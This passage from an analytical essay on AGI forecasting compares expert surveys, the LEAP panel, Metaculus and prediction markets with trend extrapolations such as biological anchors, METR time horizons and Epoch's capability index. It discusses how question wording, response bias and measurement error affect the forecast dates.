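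Answers elsewhere in the survey count against another possible explanation, that respondents pictured physical work when they read "occupations" and mental work when they read "tasks". Respondents gave even odds that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years. Before the FAOL question, the survey also asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77). If respondents had been thinking mainly of physical work, one would expect more of them to have named manual trades such as plumbing.

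A third suggestion is that respondents forecast when companies would actually replace workers, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Some probably did, but even a delay as long as the one in factories' adoption of electricity would account for only part of the 69-year gap.

The most convincing explanation for the difference between the two groups' answers is the order of the questions. People in the FAOL group first had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the question about all occupations. People in the HLMI group read "every task" without first thinking of a hard case, and may have taken it to mean something like "most tasks". A survey could test this by asking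 people to name the hardest task they can think of before asking them about HLMI.

Similar groups of researchers give similar forecasts when a survey is repeated with the same wording, but changing the wording can move the forecast date by a lifetime. Most researchers probably do not have a settled date in mind and work one out on the spot from whatever the question makes them think of. Averaging thousands of answers cancels out individual mistakes, but not an influence that affects everyone who reads the question.

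The way a question is asked affects other people's estimates too. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Graduates who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave far lower estimates, and answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of nearly a million. Training in mathematics may reduce such effects, but the HLMI and FAOL results show that it does not remove them.

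Adamczewski proposes combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast, and is moderately confident that this would be an improvement. The combined date for even odds would fall between 2047 and 2116. Quoting that date would be fairer than quoting only 2047, as most accounts of the survey do, because nothing in the survey shows that the HLMI answers are better. But it would still average the answers of two groups that seem to have understood the question differently.

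### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. The survey describes a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in less than five years. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at "about even" (41–60%), and so was much less certain than Good, who used the word "unquestionably".

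Respondents also forecast what would happen once HLMI existed. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the median answers were 10% and 60% over the same periods. Each question went to about 300 people.

Most respondents therefore expect an acceleration, but not an immediate one. This is a little surprising, because HLMI by definition does every research task better and more cheaply than any human worker. The survey did not ask for reasons, but respondents may have been thinking of obstacles that economists raise, such as scarce computing power and slow experiments. They may also have imagined a weaker machine than the definition describes, which would fit the HLMI group's apparently loose reading of "every task".

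The median answers to these questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, except that the chance of vastly superior AI within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%. Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner because of new chatbots, but they did not change their view of what would follow. Either they base that view on general reasoning that new products do not affect, or they have thought about it so little that they choose the same round numbers each time.

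### Who answers and who is asked

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Results from a survey with a low response rate can still be representative if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but with so many missing, even a small difference between the two groups matters. For example, if respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 on average and nonrespondents would have given it 40%, the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%.

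Most of the argument about the survey has concerned another finding, the median estimate of a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Scientific American published a criticism titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In a comment on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that researchers who are not worried about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

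Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that there would be questions about extinction. AI Impacts offered $50 to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. About a tenth of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, too few to determine the overall median. The best evidence is that people who had thought about these effects only a little or very little also gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction.

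This is a good defence of the risk figure but a weaker defence of the dates. The response rate also compares well with the 4% in a larger 2025 survey of AI researchers. But researchers can be unworried about extinction and still expect machines to match people very soon, so agreement between those who had thought about the risks and those who had not isn't direct evidence about timing. The differences AI Impacts found would, if anything, make the published date too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents and were less likely to reply.

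A survey could be biased even if every AI researcher answered it, because people who doubt that machines can ever match human thought are less likely to spend a career trying to build such machines. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may therefore contain too many people who are optimistic about the field. Comparing those who reply with those who don't cannot detect this bias, because both groups have chosen to work on AI. This makes it hard to refute the charge that respondents believe in the premise from the outset. However, the charge is difficult to reconcile with a forecast of 2116 for full automation, or with the fact that AI has reached most recent milestones sooner than researchers expected.

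A survey's results can depend more on how the organisers define an expert than on who replies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Researchers who publish at large conferences cover a much wider range of specialities, and many have no reason to follow the most advanced models. It isn't obvious which group's forecasts should be more accurate. The first group has probably thought harder about the question, but its members may have joined the field because they already expected HLMI soon.

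### Whether researchers want AI to slow down

Recent surveys have also asked what researchers want to happen. In 2023 AI Impacts asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two results do not measure how far opinion has moved, because the questions differ and the pace that makes someone most optimistic is not quite the same as a policy they would support.

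These preferences matter for forecasts because researchers who want a slowdown may help to bring one about. The HLMI question tells respondents to assume no "major negative disruption" to science, but does not specify whether a deliberate slowdown would count as one. Respondents who agree about the technology may therefore give different dates, with later dates from those who allow for a slowdown.

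## Panels of experts and superforecasters

AI Impacts surveys a largely new group of researchers each time, so when its median date changes, it is hard to tell how many researchers changed their minds. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can see who changed their forecasts and in which direction, read the reasons panel members gave, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. They can also put the same questions to people outside the field to learn whether the experts see anything that others miss.

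### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP, its standing panel, in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament, which dealt mainly with world politics.

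Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute asks for written reasons. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90. The institute pays experts $2,000 a year to take part, and adds prizes for good reasoning and for accuracy.

The accuracy prizes use a scoring rule that rewards people most, on average, for stating the probability they actually believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the error. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and says so, can expect an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. Saying 100% would raise the average penalty to 0.30.

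This does little for a forecast about 2050, because nobody can collect the prize for decades. The institute instead hopes to identify people who forecast well over a few years and then look at their long-run forecasts. That helps only if those people also forecast well over decades. Short-range accuracy may not separate experts from superforecasters either, since the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-range questions of a 2022 tournament, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

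The people who accept LEAP's invitation differ from those who decline. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, and the main results barely changed.

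The experts disagree a great deal. Across the questions that allowed a range, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and experts' own uncertainty for the other 49%. The median is therefore a middle position that many panellists reject.

### What the panel expected in spring 2026

In LEAP's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. In the first three waves, however, superforecasters had tended to expect slightly less progress than experts.

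Panellists also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, the three groups expected AI to complete tasks of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result above the public's figure and just below the other two.

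The experts thus expect a gap of about twenty years between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outperforms professionals in every desk job. They have some reason to expect this under LEAP's test, because a single occupation in which AI still trailed professionals could delay AGI for years. Someone who thinks programming skill carries over easily to other desk work would expect a much shorter gap.

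The wave also repeated a question from summer 2025, so individual panellists' answers can be compared over time. Panellists used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, to predict how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

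| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Average expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

This overall shift was modest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by as much. Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most. In 2025, the level they most often chose as likeliest was "technology of the decade", and nine months later it was "technology of the century".

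On average, experts in the 2026 survey gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their other answers imply a much lower chance, roughly 20%, of agreed AGI by 2039. The first figure is an average and the second is based on medians, so they are not strictly comparable, but many experts apparently think AI could rival the greatest inventions of the past thousand years without passing the panel's test for AGI.

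### When a vote decides the answer

No instrument can measure AGI, so the institute chose to have the panel vote on whether it has arrived. This gives the question a definite answer, but panellists are then forecasting their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. A vote in 2050 would also require someone to keep LEAP going long after the three years the institute has planned, and to replace members who leave.

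Suppose a panellist thinks there is an 87.5% chance that AGI will exist by 2100, and a 10% chance that the panel will get it wrong, whether or not AGI exists. She should then put the chance of a majority agreeing that AGI exists at 80% (0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1). A colleague who trusts the panel completely would give the same answer if he thought the chance of AGI was only 80%.

The institute itself confused the two kinds of belief when it reported LEAP's first wave. It had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance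 of rapid progress.

A forum writer known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that three different questions had become mixed up:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it isn't. The chance that "rapid" wins is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Her best estimate of its share of the vote is about 35% if the scoring penalty is the square of the error, as in LEAP, and about 20% if it is the size of the error.

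Hardly anyone would work this out in the middle of a survey, especially when the question, with its descriptions of the scenarios, was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Others probably did too, so it is impossible to know which of the three questions the 23% is an answer to.

The institute corrected its wording, and the paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The institute defended the use of a vote because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true, and it would otherwise be unable to score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's leaders, added that even a panellist who would call any outcome rapid can usefully predict how the others will vote.

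titotal accepts that the mistake affects one question out of eighteen and leaves the other findings standing. But it was one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to quote it. His proposed remedy is to ask people directly how likely they think rapid progress is, and to add a separate question about the vote for scoring. This seems right. Nobody can win a prize for the direct answer, but it is the one most readers want.

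Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher by 2030, so a panellist who expected less had no suitable option and may have started from an ambitious forecast.

### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it at any time. It lists in advance the tests that will settle its two main questions on general AI. For the "general AI" question, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and have general robotic skills.

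The tests for "weakly general AI" are easier. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they include solving the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must pass all the tests and be able to explain how it works.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the general-AI test as both too strict and too lax. The robotics requirement could delay the date even if AI could already do most desk work. But the test does not cover long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

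The community median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has changed a lot since the question opened that August. The medians below come from Metaculus, 80,000 Hours and a page saved by Longterm Wiki.

| When forecasters answered | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | About 50 |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5 |
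| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6½ |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | Just over 4 |

Most of the change came before 2025. Since then the median has gone back and forth by about three years, well within the forecasters' uncertainty. In mid-2026 the middle half of the community's forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The forecast date for weakly general AI once fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. By mid-2026, the median had slipped to September 2027. AI had improved greatly in the meantime, so the delay probably has more to do with the tests than with AI progress. The question requires someone to test the system and announce the result, and developers have little reason to check whether their newest model can finish an old video game.

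Metaculus forecasters expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with a middle range from eight months to almost ten years. Only 357 people had answered that question, compared with about 1,800 for the question on weakly general AI.

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 30% chance. Manifold runs prediction markets with play money. In April 2025, traders on its market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* put the chance at 5%. In a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance at 76% that the market's creator would not be comfortable using the name AGI for the first system to pass Metaculus's tests. The outcome of that market depends on one person's judgement, whereas LEAP at least relies on a majority.

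Markets are poorly suited to distant dates. Someone who buys a contract on AGI by 2050 may wait more than twenty years for it to pay out, and could use the money for other things in the meantime. The evidence for crowd forecasts also comes from much shorter periods. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, with forecasts that looked ahead by hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

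### Why panels expect AGI later than insiders do

Leaders of AI companies have given much earlier dates than LEAP. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The specialists at the AI Futures Project now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

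Definitions account for part of the difference. A company could have an AI that outperforms its own researchers years before most LEAP panellists agree that a product on sale beats nine in ten professionals in every desk job at an acceptable price. But forecasters also disagree when they use the same test. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would pass Metaculus's general-AI test by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave a 28% chance by 2030. LEAP's date is about twenty years later than Metaculus's, even though LEAP's test requires no physical skills and so should be passed sooner. Metaculus's less demanding tests of mental work may explain some of that gap.

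The date of a survey matters too. ChatGPT appeared between those two forecasts, and Samotsvety's dates had moved considerably earlier since 2022. Timing can't explain the gap between LEAP and Metaculus, however, because the Metaculus median was already September 2032 a month before LEAP's eighth wave began. It matters more when comparing LEAP with forecasts from late 2026, because the panel answered before September. That month, according to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, although formal validation could take several years. In 2025 the median LEAP expert had given only a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2030.

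Insiders may also know things that the panel doesn't, though specialist forecasters outside the companies get some of this information. Lifland and colleagues explain that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI speeds up coding twofold, after considering an internal Anthropic survey with an average answer of fourfold and another researcher's lower private estimate. Few LEAP panellists are likely to have such access, since only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies.

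If inside knowledge were the main cause, industry panellists should forecast noticeably faster progress than economists. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the groups, and these were rarely statistically significant. Doubling the weight of staff from top AI companies, from 8% to 16% of the sample, did not change the main results. This is a weak test, because many people in the industry never see the most advanced unreleased models. But Sarma and colleagues observe that even people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Seeing a model a few months early is also unlikely to move someone's forecast by twenty years, unless it changes their view of how fast AI is improving.

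The remaining explanation is base rates, meaning how often or how quickly similar things have happened before. One LEAP panellist wrote that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another compared the economy to world shipping, where more traffic makes a bottleneck in the Suez Canal more costly. Others recalled company leaders' failed predictions, such as Elon Musk's about self-driving cars. These are good reasons to expect AI to transform the economy slowly, but weaker reasons to expect AGI to arrive late, because LEAP's test requires only that a capable system be on sale, not that businesses have reorganised around it.

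The difficulty in forecasting AI's abilities is choosing the right base rate. Todd, a LEAP panellist, says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster pace. He also thinks he misjudged test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects the same number of extra points each year will underestimate progress.

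Many panellists seem to have made similar mistakes. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so reaching 33% meant solving five.

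Errors like these are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though they don't show by how much, since AGI also requires abilities that programming problems don't test. Experts would still disagree if the errors were corrected. In LEAP's first wave, one expert wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress in the next five. Another called the progress over nearly the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow within five years.

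## Extrapolating measured trends

LEAP's panellists had to judge how fast AI was improving, and many underestimated it. Other forecasters take a measured quantity that has grown steadily, extend its growth into the future, and find the year when it reaches a chosen level.

Every forecast of this kind combines a measured trend, such as the falling price of computing or the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, with a guess at which level on that trend corresponds to a given stage, such as AGI. Good data can make the trend fairly secure but usually does little to improve the guess, so a date based on a trend with narrow error bars can still be wrong by decades.

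### Biological anchors

The best-known pre-ChatGPT forecast of this type is Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Nobody then had a good measure of how close AI was to human ability, so Cotra used computing power instead. She asked when someone could afford enough of it to train a "transformative" system, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

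Cotra started from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about 10^15 calculations a second would probably be enough to match what the human brain does. She assumed that a transformative system would need about ten times as many, because engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's.

She then estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using six comparisons, or "anchors". The lowest was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 calculations a second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), this comes to 10^24 calculations, which she adjusted upwards. The highest was all the computation that nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 calculations. One of the other four was based on the size of the human genome, and three were based on how much more training neural networks need as they grow. Cotra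 gave each anchor a weight, from 5% for the human lifetime to 30% for one of the neural network estimates. She kept 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Finally, she estimated when each amount would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. These assumptions gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

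In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she now required less of the AI. She reasoned that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the remaining advances, and that training it might not require much practice on very long tasks.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is very weak evidence of how much a machine needs, because the machine may work in a completely different way, and one new method could cut the requirement by an unknown factor. Cotra's anchors also differ by as much as 17 orders of magnitude, so the median depends heavily on the weights, which are her own judgements. The report's defenders can point out that neural networks have improved very reliably with more computing power, so the price of computing must be relevant to when general AI arrives. That supports using the price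 trend, but Yudkowsky mainly objects to the estimate of how much computation a machine needs.

The assumption about algorithms has proved the least accurate. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given performance in language models was halving about every eight months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated an even faster gain in efficiency of about sixfold a year, which means the computation needed halves about every four and a half months.

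On Cotra's assumptions, cheaper computing, rising budgets and better algorithms together make the largest affordable training run about 2.5 times as effective each year. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year and the other assumptions stay the same, it becomes about 11 times as effective each year. A system that needs a training run a million times as effective as the largest affordable today would be about fifteen years away at the first rate and less than six at the second. The sixfold figure comes from a few years of unusually heavy investment and may not hold for decades.

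### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has largely replaced computing power as the trend forecasters extrapolate. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, timed them, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

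For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

h and β are fitted to that AI's results. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, β is about 0.86, and an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on 80% of twelve-minute tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 6% of 25-hour tasks.

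The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent often finishes a task several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also differ widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

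The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range from 166 to 240 days.

Growth has since been faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is a further update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to The Information, as relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working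 week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will complete, with 80% success, a task that takes a person a working year of 2,000 hours. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so the horizon has to grow about 645-fold, or double about 9.3 times. That takes 37 months at four months per doubling and 65 months at seven.

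| Target at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | End of 2029 | Autumn 2032 |

Tripling the target adds only about 1.6 doublings, or six to eleven months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the date for reaching a working year by more than two years. As long as growth stays exponential, even a large error in the target shifts the date less than a modest error in the doubling time.

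Progress since May fits the faster column. If the working week in METR's November update refers to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours, since the 50% horizon is usually four to six times as long. A horizon of 3.1 hours that doubles every four months reaches 7 to 9 hours after five or six months. The two measurements used different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check.

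### Few long tasks and wide error bars

Long tasks are expensive to test on people. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other times are estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all the tasks have no valid human time.

The best models now solve most of the long tasks, which makes their horizons hard to estimate precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the longer tasks in the November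 update are partly a response to this problem.

The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If METR has overestimated how long tasks take people, it has overestimated the horizons of old and new models alike, which leaves the slope unchanged. In a forum post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the table by five to eight months.

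ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and they require no knowledge of what colleagues decided last month. Kwa and colleagues tested how much such background knowledge matters on some of METR's own software problems. Contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A horizon of 2,000 hours therefore means a year of a newcomer's work, which an experienced insider might do in 110 to 400 hours. Matching a year of the insider's work would take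 another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for messiness, using 16 features such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. If that holds for real jobs, agents' performance on real work lags by some number of doublings, which forecasters can correct for by adding a fixed delay.

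Evidence from the autumn of 2026 makes assuming a fixed delay seem less safe. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a program rewards correct answers. This is much harder when nobody can check the answer quickly, as with the choice of a research direction. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that she gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

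The most damaging comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), is between 80% horizons on METR's scale inferred from models' benchmark scores and horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model in September 2026, Naam inferred a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

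The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, since a 50% horizon of a working week would normally go with an 80% horizon of less than ten hours. The companies' figures may also be too low. If 15% of staff requests are impossible or too vague to carry out, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. But even a true METR horizon of eight hours would be 40 times OpenAI's figure. Allowing for that gap adds 5.3 doublings, which at the faster pace moves the date for a working-year horizon from mid-2029 to early 2031.

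Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and company data depend on which tasks staff choose to give to AI. But if the slower growth continues, adding a fixed delay to the forecast will not correct it, because the horizon on real work will fall further behind the horizon on METR's tasks each year.

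### Which level counts as the target

Even a perfect trend would not establish what time horizon amounts to AGI or to an Automated Coder. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month as their example and expected AI to reach it, at 50% success, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, but they did not equate it with any of the stages. The AI Futures Model takes these trends as inputs and requires an assumption about what horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

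Cotra doubts that the scale means much for tasks longer than a few weeks. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people is nearly impossible, because each step depends on the one before. A month's project usually divides into parts, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to work on a project of any size, with some agents managing others. The target would then be far below 2,000 hours. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough could take two months. It may still work, in Cotra's view, for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

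A need for higher reliability could instead raise the target. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried out a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under this model, the horizon at 99% success is about a 69th of the horizon at 50%. METR's curve, with the fivefold gap, puts it at about a 200th. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. An employer who needs 99% success might wait six to eight doublings longer than one who accepts 50%, which would take two to two and a half years at the recent pace.

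### Epoch's capability index

A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, into one scale, so it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. Ho and colleagues developed the method because most tests become too easy for new models within a few years, so old and new models have rarely been scored on the same ones. Their method gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between the two, and finds the values that best fit all the known scores. If models A and B share one test, and B and C share another, the method can compare A with C.

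Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in autumn 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162). The order depends on the subject. Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

The index broadly agrees with METR's chart. In late 2025 Epoch AI found that the leading scores had been rising nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's doubling time also shortened around then. This is some evidence that the speed-up was not limited to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence about real work, because most benchmarks also consist of questions whose answers are easy to check, and the index's top two models were among those that fell short in Hong's test.

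The index is also less useful for forecasting dates. A time horizon at least refers to something people do, whereas nothing connects a score of 180 or 200 to a job. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a drawback of combining so many tests. To get a date from the index, a forecaster has to convert the scores into something else, as Naam did, or choose a target score with almost no basis.

### Whether the curve bends upwards

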